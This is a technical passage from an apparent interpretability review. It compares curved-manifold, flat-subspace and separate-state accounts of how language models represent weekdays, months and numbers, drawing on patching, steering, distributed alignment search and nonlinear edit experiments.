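The energy $E(h)$ is low in common regions, so $e^{-E(h)}$ behaves like a density. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much a high density shortens a step under the metric, and $\beta$ keeps the step's metric length finite in empty regions. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle, the arc from Monday to Thursday is 1.38 times as long as the straight line in ordinary distance. The arc is the shorter path under the metric if a step on the line has, on average, more than 1.38 times the metric length of a step of the same ordinary length on the arc.

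The density metric works well for a concept whose activations fill the whole curve. Weekday activations, however, cluster at the seven days, with few in the gaps between neighbours on the ring. The metric therefore favours paths that go from cluster to cluster but does little to favour an arc between them, so the shape of the path between two days comes from the fitted spline.

The **pullback metric** measures a step by its effect on the output:

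$$G_F(h) = J_F(h)^{\top}\, g_y\big(F(h)\big)\, J_F(h) + \epsilon I.$$

The function $F$ maps an activation to the model's output probabilities, and its Jacobian $J_F$ describes how those probabilities change with a small step in the activation. The metric $g_y$ measures the size of that change. Path length is the distance the output travels, plus a small penalty $\epsilon$ for movement in the many directions that leave the output unchanged. Wurgaft and colleagues measure the distance between two outputs $p$ and $q$ with the Hellinger distance, $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\lVert\sqrt p-\sqrt q\rVert$.

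They measure this distance along a second fitted curve, the behaviour manifold, which runs through the model's average unedited outputs. For weekdays this curve is also a ring, because the model puts most of the probability on one day and most of the remainder on that day's neighbours. Among all possible distributions, the shortest Hellinger path from "almost certainly Monday" to "almost certainly Thursday" lowers the probability of Monday and raises that of Thursday. The path goes through Tuesday and Wednesday only if it has to stay close to outputs that the model produces without an edit. The theory therefore assumes that a good edit passes through natural outputs, which is a reasonable aim for steering but does not follow from the geometry of probabilities.

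The manifold account's central claim is that the density and pullback metrics give nearly the same paths, as Wurgaft and colleagues report for weekdays and several other concepts. The density metric is based on where activations lie, and the pullback metric on how they affect the model's behavior. Goodfire points out that the two did not have to agree.

### What the account predicts

If the curved-manifold claim is right, equal steps along the curve should change the output by equal amounts. The flat-subspace account predicts the same for an evenly spaced ring. When later layers score each day by its direction from the centre, rotating the representation by one seventh of the circle gives each day the score that the previous day of the week had before the rotation, so each one-day step changes the output equally.

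The manifold account also predicts unnatural outputs when an edit moves an activation in a straight line instead of along the curve, but a linear read-out can produce them too. Suppose a linear read-out sets each day's logit to six times the activation's coordinate in that day's direction, and the days lie on a ring of radius one. At Monday's position, the model gives Monday 83%. Halfway to Thursday along the ring, it gives Tuesday and Wednesday 49% each. Halfway along the straight line, it gives Tuesday and Wednesday only 32% each, Monday and Thursday 13% each, and the other three days 11% combined. No unedited weekday produces such a diffuse answer.

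Sarfati and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real model. A straight edit from a mean of 300 towards 700 produced a distribution that was much too wide when its mean reached 500, while an edit along the curve kept the width closer to the original. They describe editing last-layer activations, which the model then only rescales and multiplies with its word vectors by dot product. Following the curve of natural activations can therefore be worthwhile even when the remaining read-out is almost entirely linear.

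The third prediction is that points between known values represent intermediate values. The separate-states account implies that they do not. The flat-subspace account is compatible with the prediction but does not require it, because a linear read-out assigns a score to every point in the plane, whether or not the point represents anything. With weekdays, the prediction is hard to test from the output alone. The model has no single word for a time halfway between Monday and Tuesday, so an intermediate value and an even split between the two days would both appear as roughly 50% for each. A numerical mean is easier to test, since a single peak at 500 looks quite different from two peaks at 300 and 700.

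## Patching a fitted circle or helix at known values

The earliest interventions on these curves in language models replaced one known value with another. An experimenter fits a circle or helix to the activations, calculates where a different day or number should lie on it, writes that point into the activation and lets the model finish. If the answer changes to match the new value, the fitted shape contains enough information for the later layers to produce that answer. It is harder to tell whether those layers use the curve itself or only the points for known values.

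### Writing a new day into the circle

Engels and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on two sets of prompts. The 49 weekday prompts combine seven starting days with durations of one to seven days, and the 144 month prompts combine twelve starting months with twelve durations. Both models made many mistakes on the weekday prompts, with Mistral getting 31 right and Llama 29. On the month prompts, Mistral got 125 right and Llama 143.

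The edit takes place at the token for the starting day. Engels and colleagues first ran PCA on the activations there and kept the top five components, because a probe with thousands of inputs and so few prompts would fit noise. They then trained a linear probe, a matrix $P$ with two rows and five columns, to map those five coordinates as closely as possible to the day's ideal place on a unit circle:

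$$P = \arg\min_{P'} \sum_j \left\lVert P'\,W h_j - \text{circle}(\alpha_j)\right\rVert^2, \qquad \text{circle}(\alpha) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right).$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation in prompt $j$, $\alpha_j$ is its day number, and the rows of $W$ are the five components. For months, 12 replaces 7. The probe identifies one plane within the five dimensions. The other dimensions also contain information about the duration, which accounts for much of the straight-line structure in the plots.

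To change the day to $\alpha'$, they wrote the target point into that plane and set everything outside it to its average:

$$h^* = \bar h + W^{\top}P^{+}\big(\text{circle}(\alpha') - P\,W\bar h\big).$$

The vector $\bar h$ is the average activation over all prompts, and the pseudoinverse $P^{+}$ converts a point in the plane back into five coordinates. (The published formula shortens the last term to $\bar h$.) Applying the probe to $h^*$ returns exactly $\text{circle}(\alpha')$. The right-hand side does not include the original prompt's activation, so at a given layer the patch replaces the activation with one of seven vectors, one for each target day. The duration is still available to the model at the duration token.

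Engels and colleagues edited every prompt towards every other starting value, which gives 294 edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months. They scored each edit by the logit of the originally correct answer minus the logit of the correct answer for the new starting value. A negative difference means the new answer is now more probable than the original one. At −2.58, for example, it is about 13 times as probable.

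The experiment compared the circular patch with three baselines. One copies the whole activation from a run with the target day and serves as an upper bound. Another copies only the top five PCA coordinates from that run. The last replaces the whole activation with the average activation over all prompts, which removes the old day without supplying a new one. In early layers, the circular patch was almost as effective as copying the whole activation, and it usually beat the five-coordinate patch. The circular patch's effect dropped around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final position.

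The circular patch outperforms the patch of five PCA coordinates even though the circle's plane lies inside those five dimensions. The way the two patches treat the rest of the activation could alone explain this result. The circular patch averages out the rest, while the PCA patch leaves it in place, where it may still contain the old day and counteract the edit. A fairer baseline would copy the five coordinates and average out the rest.

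The comparison with patching the whole activation is more informative. Patching two coordinates changed the answer almost as much as patching thousands, even though everything else at that token was the same for every prompt. This is good evidence that the later layers can identify the day from the plane alone.

However, the score compares only two answers, so a third day could still rank above both. This matters most for weekdays, where Engels and colleagues patched all 49 prompts, including those the model got wrong. Mistral answered with the day before the correct one in 13 of its 18 mistakes.

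### A plane found without the weekday questions

A probe trained on weekday questions may find a plane that fits little beyond those questions. Engels and colleagues therefore also tried a plane found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They trained the autoencoder on layer 8 of Mistral, using a dictionary of 65,536 directions and more than a billion tokens of text.

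To group related directions, they linked each one to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and cut links with a similarity below 0.5. This left about 2,700 clusters, one of which responded to weekdays. When they rebuilt activations from that cluster alone, the days formed a circle in the second and third principal components. The activations from the 49 weekday questions also formed a circle in this plane, so they fitted a circular probe there and repeated the patch.

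At layer 8, the average logit difference was −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with the ordinary probe. The layer-8 probe from the autoencoder's plane still worked at layer 6, with an average of −2.32, but the ordinary probe did not, with an average of 0.029. Neighbouring layers usually have similar representations, so a probe that captures something the model uses should still work two layers away. The ordinary probe had probably also fitted details peculiar to layer 8.

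Engels and colleagues picked out the interesting clusters by looking through plots of roughly 2,000, and they used the day labels to fit the circle within the plane, so the search was not completely blind. Even so, the autoencoder had never been trained on the task, which makes overfitting a much less likely explanation of the patching results. But the autoencoder found a flat plane that contains the day, as the flat-subspace account predicts.

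### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a similar test on addition problems $a+b$, with both numbers between 0 and 99. They mainly used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that solved 80.5% of the problems.

The researchers chose the curve after examining how the model represents single numbers. The first principal component rose in nearly a straight line from 0 to 99. A Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves, showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They added period 100 because that component was also large and our number system is decimal. The peak at period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, so the choice of periods needed support from the patching experiments.

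The fitted activation for the number $a$ is

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right],$$

with periods $T = 2, 5, 10, 100$. Each column of $C$ is a vector in activation space, and linear regression finds the columns that fit best. The waves of period 10 return to the same point every ten numbers, so they represent the units digit. At period 2, the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, and the sine is always zero. This "circle" is really two points on a line.

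To test the fit, they ran the model on a problem $a'+b$, overwrote the activation at $a'$ with $\text{helix}(a)$, and measured how far the logit of the answer to $a+b$ rose. They averaged over 100 pairs of problems that the model could solve. For comparison, they also patched in the real activation for $a$, its first nine PCA components, a fit with the circles but no linear term, and a polynomial fit with terms $a, a^2, \dots, a^9$. They also tried five other tasks. The table gives the rise in the logit at the best layer for each patch.

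| Task | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | PCA | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 6.13 | 8.34 |
| $a-23$ | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 6.16 | 7.45 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.65 | 7.86 |
| $a$ odd or even | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 4.77 | 6.70 |

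For addition, patching in the fitted helix achieves 86% of the effect of patching in the whole activation. The circles alone achieve 82%, so the straight term adds little. The polynomial achieves only 37%. Since a polynomial fit can also produce a straight line, this poor result is evidence against the model adding numbers using only each number's position along a single axis.

The polynomial probably fails because it can't represent fast-changing properties such as evenness and the units digit. A polynomial of degree nine can change direction at most eight times, whereas whole numbers alternate between even and odd at every step. A table that listed each number's units digit and evenness, with nothing in between, would have the same advantage over the polynomial. Since the polynomial is a smooth curve too, the comparison does not show that the model uses the curve between the numbers.

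Kantamneni and Tegmark also checked whether nine functions are flexible enough to fit almost anything. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting the helix, the resulting patches had no effect. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in the remaining 20%, the helix and the circles still beat PCA. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation hurt the model's performance on addition about as much as removing the whole activation, so the helix is necessary as well as sufficient for much of what GPT-J does when it adds.

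The helix does worse than PCA on three tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5, and solving $x-a=0$. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model may represent numbers with additional structure that the helix misses. On division by 5, the polynomial does as well as the helix, perhaps because the answer depends mainly on a number's approximate size and very little on its units digit.

PCA is also a fairly weak baseline for the flat-subspace account. It chooses directions by variance and ignores the number labels, while the regression that fits the helix uses them. The helix itself lies in a flat subspace of at most nine dimensions, so where it beats PCA, the regression may just have found a better flat subspace. A stronger baseline would be a subspace of the same size, trained so that patching it produces the intended output.

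### Steering and sharpening the circles in month questions

Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition, so its circles for these questions also have decimal periods. Feucht and colleagues steered along these circles towards a target number. A target of 6, for example, should make the model answer "June" whatever the question. The target month received a high probability on average, but the effect varied a lot between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "Seven months after January" but failed for most on "Three months after January". The experiments on weekdays and addition also reported average effects, which can hide this kind of variation.

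In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether neater circles would make the same model more accurate. The model initially gave correct answers to 36.3% of 1,074 questions about which month falls up to 95 months after a given one. They then trained small sets of additional weights in two ways. The first was the usual method of rewarding correct answers. The second ignored the answers and only pulled the activations at layer 18 towards ideal points on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, for both the starting month and the number of months to add. Accuracy rose to 71.9% with the usual training and 73.3% with the circle training, and both made the circles sharper.

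Todd and colleagues then patched the sharpened coordinates from the trained models into the original model, prompt by prompt. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, and patching a random subspace of the same size had about the same effect. Patching the 16 directions in which the trained and original activations differed most recovered most of the improvement from training.

The training on circles must therefore have helped by changing something outside the circles, even though it targeted only the circles. Replacing one month with another in a fitted circle can redirect the model's answer, but this does not show that the circle contains everything the model's accuracy depends on.

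### Why these results fit separate points too

At a known day, Gupta and colleagues' steering formula simply adds the difference between two centroids, so the shape of the curve between the days doesn't affect the result. Patches at the seven centroids would give identical results if the curve passed through them in the order Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday.

The circular patch has the same limitation. It writes in one of seven fixed vectors, so an experimenter could take those vectors from a table instead of the circle, and the model would give the same answers. On the separate-states account, the model has a distinct state for each day, and a patch succeeds because it puts the model into the right one.

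The helix provides somewhat more evidence, because it predicted useful activations for numbers left out of the fit. That would be impossible if the states were unrelated, so they must be arranged regularly enough that the positions of some numbers can be used to predict the positions of others. But Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in only whole numbers, so their results don't show whether the points between those numbers are meaningful.

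Weekdays are even less informative because there are only seven. A constant and three sine-cosine pairs make seven functions, which can fit any seven points exactly, in any order. Engels and colleagues use a single pair, which is more restrictive, but none of their three baselines shuffles the days. Such a baseline would show how much the patch's effect depends on their order.

Straight edits also work at known values. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, used the same 144 month questions with 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Without fitting a circle, they calculated the difference between the centroids for each pair of months, added it at the token for the starting month, and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the new answer. These edits had a strong effect through roughly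 the first two thirds of the layers. In the last third, the effective edits were at the final position and used centroids of prompts grouped by the model's answer. They found the same division in weekday and clock questions.

Gupta and colleagues saw a similar shift from the weekday token to the answer position when they steered Llama-3.1-8B along the fitted ring. At the weekday token, about 70% of the edits produced the correct new answer up to layer 14, and none did by layer 22. At the answer position, no edit worked before layer 18, but the success rate reached 83% by layer 31. The day could be read perfectly from the weekday token from layer 2 onwards, even in layers where editing it had no effect. Straight and curved edits thus work in the same parts of the network, as expected, since they are the same edit at every known day.

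### One vector from several starting days

A more revealing test at known values would add the same "one day later" vector to several different days. None of the weekday and month experiments above does this, since each edit either overwrites the original value or uses a vector made for that particular pair of values.

The following calculation shows what to expect on an ideal circle; it is a worked example and not a measurement from a model. Place the seven days evenly on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and Tuesday at about 51°. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is

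$$v = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{7} - 1,\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi}{7}\right) \approx (-0.377,\ 0.782).$$

Thursday is at about 154°, or $(-0.901,\ 0.434)$. Adding $v$ gives $(-1.278,\ 1.216)$, which is at 136° and 1.76 from the centre. The nearest day is still Thursday, and the vector has moved the point back towards Wednesday. The same sum for all seven days gives:

| Starting day | Angle after adding $v$ | Distance from centre | Nearest day |
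|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (0°) | 51° | 1.00 | Tuesday |
| Tuesday (51°) | 81° | 1.58 | Wednesday |
| Wednesday (103°) | 109° | 1.86 | Wednesday |
| Thursday (154°) | 136° | 1.76 | Thursday |
| Friday (206°) | 165° | 1.32 | Thursday |
| Saturday (257°) | 198° | 0.63 | Friday |
| Sunday (309°) | 0° | 0.25 | Monday |

If the days lay along a single axis, $v$ would move every day forward by one, at least until the end of the axis. On the circle, it moves only three of the seven days forward, leaves Wednesday and Thursday where they were, and moves Friday and Saturday back a day. Some of the points lie far outside the circle, where a model might fail just because the activation is unusual. Friday and Saturday would be the most useful cases in a real experiment because such general damage would be unlikely to turn Friday into Thursday and Saturday into Friday.

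Such a result would count against the single-direction account but not against the flat-subspace account. The table assumes that later layers use the angle, as a sweep of different angles and radii by Engels and colleagues suggests for Mistral. A linear read-out that scores each day by its direction from the centre also uses the angle. On the flat-subspace account, "one day later" can be a linear operation, a rotation of the plane by one seventh of a turn. A single matrix can perform this rotation from every starting day, although adding a single fixed vector cannot.

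The test could also distinguish two flat arrangements. If the days lie in the plane of the circle, adding $v$ to Thursday leaves Thursday ahead, with Wednesday a close second and Tuesday far behind. If each day instead had its own perpendicular direction, Thursday and Tuesday would tie. The real centroids also vary outside the plane, so a model's response might fall between these two patterns.

A failure of the fixed vector would still not be evidence of a curve. For example, the period-2 component of the number helix is a straight axis, with even numbers at 1 and odd numbers at −1. A "+1" vector built from 0 and 1 moves this coordinate by −2. Adding it to 7 moves the coordinate from −1 to −3, but 8 is at 1. The fixed vector fails because adding one has to lower the coordinate of an even number and raise that of an odd one.

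## When linear edits fail and a nonlinear edit succeeds

The simplest linear edit adds one fixed vector to an activation. A researcher can also swap the activation's coordinates in a flat subspace, which works for concepts with many values. The evidence against linear accounts therefore looks most decisive when every subspace swap fails but a specified nonlinear edit works. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) report this outcome for small networks that repeat sequences. How much the result proves depends on how well they searched for a subspace and how much freedom the nonlinear edit had.

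### Searching for a subspace to swap

The usual search method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues proposed. The researcher states a hypothesis as a small algorithm, such as "add the number of days to the starting day", and picks one of its variables, say the starting day. DAS then looks for a subspace of the activation that plays the role of that variable.

Suppose one prompt asks for two days after Monday and another for six days after Friday. At the final token, the activation can contain both the starting day and the number of days. The researcher copies the activation's coordinates in a candidate subspace from the second run into the first. If the subspace contains only the starting day, the model should answer "Sunday", which is two days after Friday. "Wednesday" would mean that the copied coordinates had no effect, and "Thursday" would mean that they also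 carried over the number six.

DAS makes many such swaps and uses gradient descent to adjust the subspace until the model's answers match the algorithm's, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The score on new swaps is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the model gives the algorithm's answer}}{\text{all swaps tested}}.$$

The search succeeds for weekdays. Feucht and colleagues report an IIA above 95% for both the starting day and the number of days in Llama-3.1-8B, just before the MLP in layer 18. After that layer, swapping the answer itself gives an IIA of 100%.

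The manifold account also predicts that a swap will work, because the weekday ring lies in a flat subspace. A swap should fail only if the directions that encode the day also encode another variable that has to stay the same.

A failed search is harder to interpret. There may be no suitable subspace, but gradient descent may also have stopped at a poor solution, the subspace may have been too small, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong variable.

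### Sequences stored like the layers of an onion

Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and store information about earlier tokens in a single vector, the hidden state. Each network read between one and nine random symbols from a set of 30, followed by a start marker, and then had to repeat the symbols in order. Each symbol it produced became its next input. The hidden states had between 48 and 1,024 dimensions.

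The researchers first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own subspace. Their version of DAS learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position, which let some positions have larger subspaces than others. If the guess were right, replacing the subspaces for the first and third positions of "X d Y c" with those from "b 4 a 1" would make the network produce "b d a c". Their second guess was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring symbols, so changing one symbol would require swapping two subspaces.

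The table gives the average accuracy over five training runs, in per cent. The last row is for the nonlinear edit.

| Size of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating without an edit | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear swap, single symbols | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear swap, pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion edit | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

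A linear edit can fail because it targets the wrong variable, even when the representation is linear. In the networks of size 256, swapping single symbols worked only 18% of the time, but swapping pairs worked 97% of the time. If the researchers had tested only single symbols, they might have concluded that these networks had no linear representation of the sequence.

At sizes 48 and 64, both searches failed. Csordás and colleagues then looked at the gates, which control how much of each new input enters the hidden state. In a large network, the gates for different coordinates closed sharply at different positions. In a network of size 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, which suggested that each symbol entered at a smaller scale than the one before.

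They built a toy model to show how this could work. With a shrinking factor of 0.4, the sequence $a, b, c$ becomes

$$h = a + 0.4\,b + 0.16\,c,$$

where each letter stands for that symbol's vector. The largest part is $a$, so the network produces $a$ first. It then receives $a$ as input and subtracts it, which leaves $b$ as the largest part. Because the network peels off one layer at a time, Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. In the toy model the factor must be below 0.5, so that all the later symbols together never outweigh the current one.

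A subspace swap can't change only the second symbol here. Every position uses the same directions, so any coordinates that contain part of $b$ may also contain part of $a$ and $c$. The right edit adds $0.4\,(d-b)$, which replaces $b$ with $d$ at the scale of the second position. Adding $d-b$ without scaling it would make $d$ as strong as $a$ and disrupt the first position.

For the trained networks, the researchers learned a vector $E$ for each symbol and a scale $s_j$ for each position $j$:

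$$h' = h + s_j \odot \big(E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}\big), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b.$$

Here $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are vectors with one entry per coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The edit worked only 21% of the time when $\gamma$ and $\beta$ were fixed at 1, so that it did not learn how the scale changes with position.

### Was the search at fault?

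Csordás and colleagues checked whether DAS could work in such small networks by training some that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence. Without that feedback, a network cannot remove symbols from its hidden state one at a time. Swapping pairs worked 95% of the time at size 64, so DAS can find subspaces in a network of that size. It worked only 18% of the time at size 48, and those networks were also worse at the task. The control therefore supports the negative result at size 64 but provides little evidence about size 48.

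Even at size 64, the control shows only that DAS finds subspaces in a network that learned a different solution. The original network could still have subspaces that are harder to find, but tests that do not use DAS make this less likely. An MLP trained to read the whole sequence at once from the original network's hidden state succeeded only 4% of the time, although it is nonlinear. A GRU that received its own outputs succeeded 98% of the time. These results fit an onion representation, in which one has to remove the earlier symbols before reading the later ones.

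The onion edit's success is weak evidence of a nonlinear representation unless the linear swaps also fail, because the edit also worked about 95% of the time in the largest networks, where each position has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues explain that the edit can imitate those networks' gates because each coordinate has its own rate of decay. Even with this flexibility, the edit worked only 41% of the time in the size-64 networks without feedback.

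The number of parameters does not explain the onion edit's advantage either. At size 64, the onion edit has 2,176 learned numbers, while the rotation matrix in the linear search has 4,096 entries, of which about 2,000 can vary independently. However, the experimenter specifies which old symbol the onion edit subtracts, while the linear swap has to remove the old symbol without that information.

For a given position and pair of symbols, the onion edit adds the same vector to every hidden state, as ordinary steering does. A table with a separate vector for each symbol at each position could therefore reproduce the onion edit, so adding vectors can do at least as well. The table would need 17,280 numbers at size 64, though, so the onion is a much simpler description.

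The experiment is good evidence against separate subspaces for each position, and weaker evidence against linearity in Olah's sense. The symbols' vectors still add, which satisfies half of his definition. The onion representation violates the other half, because a longer vector means an earlier position rather than a more intense feature. The experiment also doesn't support curved manifolds, since the edit that works doesn't follow a curve. "Nonlinear" covers many arrangements, and ruling out flat subspaces does not show which one a network uses.

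### When a nonlinear edit can always succeed

The onion edit has a fixed form, but a researcher could instead train a flexible nonlinear map to find the variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that success with such a map would mean almost nothing.

They consider an invertible map $\phi$ that turns an activation into new coordinates. The experimenter swaps some of those coordinates and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. Ordinary DAS is the special case in which $\phi$ is a rotation or reflection. Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible map, there is always one that gives perfect IIA for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

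- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The algorithm must also give the right answers when nobody intervenes. The theorem covers swaps whose values come from real inputs, which are the swaps researchers normally use.

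The proof works because $\phi$ can itself compute the algorithm's variable. Each activation identifies the input that produced it, so $\phi$ can compute the variable's value for that input, put it in one coordinate, and keep the remaining information in the spare coordinates. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ determines the algorithm's answer and returns an activation that makes the network give that answer. The edit can therefore succeed even if the network never computed the variable.

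If the theorem's conditions hold for weekday questions, some map gives perfect swaps for an algorithm that stores days on a ring, and another map does so for an algorithm that stores them as a binary code. We therefore could not use perfect IIA to determine which of the two algorithms the model uses.

The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that training would find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained one. They used a reversible residual network, whose input can be computed exactly from its output. In one task, a small MLP received four vectors and had to determine whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. Swaps with a linear map worked much less well in the third layer than in the first two, but swaps with the nonlinear map worked almost perfectly in all three. Even in MLPs with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA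 of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The drop in the third layer shows that a variable can seem to disappear when it has only become harder to change with a linear swap. Feucht and colleagues saw a similar drop of about 80 points for the starting month after layer 18 of Llama, and concluded that the model had used up that information. Their other experiments support this conclusion, but the drop alone could also mean that the month remains in the activation in nonlinear form.

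The second task used Pythia language models with between 31 and 410 million parameters. The model reads a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. In the largest model, an eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Untrained models of every size gave perfect results. The Pythia models do not meet the theorem's last condition, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

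In the equality task, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that copies the first vector and computes the answer from it in one step. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed near 50% with every map, which they attribute to the map having too little capacity. In practice, a nonlinear map's success therefore depends on its size and training, which are the experimenter's choices rather than properties of the network.

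Restricting maps to linear ones removes the theorem's problem but assumes part of what a test between linear and curved accounts should find out. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Linear maps also sometimes reached a higher IIA than the Pythia model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too may partly learn the task. Sutter and colleagues also cite work by Makelov and colleagues in which swapping a linear subspace changed the output by activating a parallel pathway.

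### Does fitting the curve to natural activations help?

Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the variable should be a position on a manifold, and that fitting the manifold to naturally occurring activations helps rule out degenerate solutions. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on the network's outputs after each swap, which let the maps learn the task. Wurgaft and colleagues fit their spline to unedited activations, so it can't adapt to make the edit work.

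One could test this reply on a language model with random weights. One could still fit a spline through its weekday centroids, but moving an activation from one centroid to another should not make the model name the right day. If the edit fails there and succeeds in the trained model, the success must come from the trained model.

For weekdays, the fitting method also doesn't assume that the days are in calendar order. Wurgaft and colleagues take each day's coordinate from its angle in the top two principal components, so the spline would have followed whatever order the days had around the circle.

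The restriction applies mainly to the known days, because unedited activations do little to constrain the curve between those days. A table of seven centroids and a plane found by PCA also come from natural activations. The reply therefore answers the objection that the edit could succeed in any network, but it gives no reason to prefer a curve to a flat subspace or to separate states.

### Safeguards for a fair comparison

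Researchers once faced the same problem with probes, since a powerful probe can learn a concept that the model does not use. Sutter and colleagues note that the field never agreed on a solution, but several of the precautions researchers used with probes also apply to edits.

The nonlinear edit should have few parameters, and the researcher should fix its form before measuring its effect. The onion edit meets these criteria fairly well, because its form came from looking at the gates. But its symbol vectors and scales were trained on the network's outputs, so it needs stricter controls than a curve fitted only to activations. Reporting accuracy for maps of increasing size also helps show how much of the success depends on the map's capacity.

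The edit should fail when it is fitted to a shuffled order. For the onion, one could shuffle the position numbers before learning the scales, since a smooth decay should not fit a random order. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix passed a control of this kind. For weekdays, the control works only with a restrictive shape, such as a circle with a single sine and cosine, because a spline can fit the days in any order.

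The test should include values that the researcher left out of the fit, not only new prompts. The nonlinear maps for the Pythia models worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when the names in the test were all new. Csordás and colleagues tested new sequences, but the training data for their edit probably included every symbol in every position. A stricter test would leave out some combinations, such as "d" in the fourth position, and predict their vectors from the symbol and the position separately. The table of separate vectors would have no entry for these combinations, so the test would also show whether the simpler description captures real structure in the representation.

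For a fair comparison, the linear edit needs the same capacity, the same information and the same part of the activation to work with as the curved edit. The comparison by Wurgaft and colleagues doesn't meet this standard. According to their appendix, the curved edit changes only 64 principal components and keeps the rest of the prompt's activation, while the linear edit replaces the whole activation with a point between two centroids. Any difference between the results could come partly from losing the rest of the prompt's activation in the linear edit. Moving along a straight line within the same 64 components would be a fairer linear edit to compare.

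Leaving out one weekday would combine the last two safeguards. Suppose a researcher predicts Wednesday's position from a circle fitted to the other six days, and compares it with the linear prediction, the midpoint between Tuesday and Thursday. If the days are evenly spaced on the circle, both predictions lie in the same direction from the centre, but the midpoint is 62% as far out. A linear read-out that gives each day 83% probability at its own place on the circle would give Wednesday 66% at the midpoint. "Wednesday" would be the top answer in both cases, so counting correct answers would miss the difference. The curved edit gives the more confident answer even though the read-out in this example is linear.

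## Moving between two values along a line or along the curve

Straight and curved edits differ only between the known days, so to compare them, researchers must stop partway between two days and look at the model's whole output, not just its top answer. Wurgaft and colleagues made this comparison for weekdays and several other concepts, and the manifold account rests largely on their results.

### Fifty stops between two days

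The experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B on addition questions, with 49 prompts about weekdays, 84 about months, 48 about letters of the alphabet and 909 about people's ages. All the edits took place at the last token in layer 28, late enough for the model to have worked out its answer.

The researchers fitted a cubic spline through the centroids for the answers, using 64 principal components. The spline forms a closed loop for weekdays and months, and an open curve for letters and ages. They took pairs of values, such as Tuesday and Friday, and placed 50 points along the straight line between the two centroids and 50 along the curve. At each point, they edited the same 16 prompts and averaged the outputs.

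Probability passed from each value to its neighbour along the curve, for instance from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between non-neighbouring values, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, tokens unrelated to the task received more probability than any single value.

Goodfire's demonstration of the method moves from Monday to Friday. The straight path again produces words that aren't days, while the curved path goes through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Because the days form a ring, the curved path could also go backward through the weekend, which takes three steps instead of four, so a person has to choose the route.

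### How natural is an edited output?

To measure the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues compared the edited outputs with the model's ordinary ones. For weekdays, they recorded the probability of each of the seven days and grouped the remaining probability into an eighth category. They fitted a second spline, the behaviour manifold, through the average unedited output for each answer. They used the square roots of the probabilities so that ordinary distance is proportional to the Hellinger distance.

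They then added up how far the output strays from this curve over the 50 points of a path, and called the total its energy:

$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{50}\ \min_{q}\left(-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i}\right).$$

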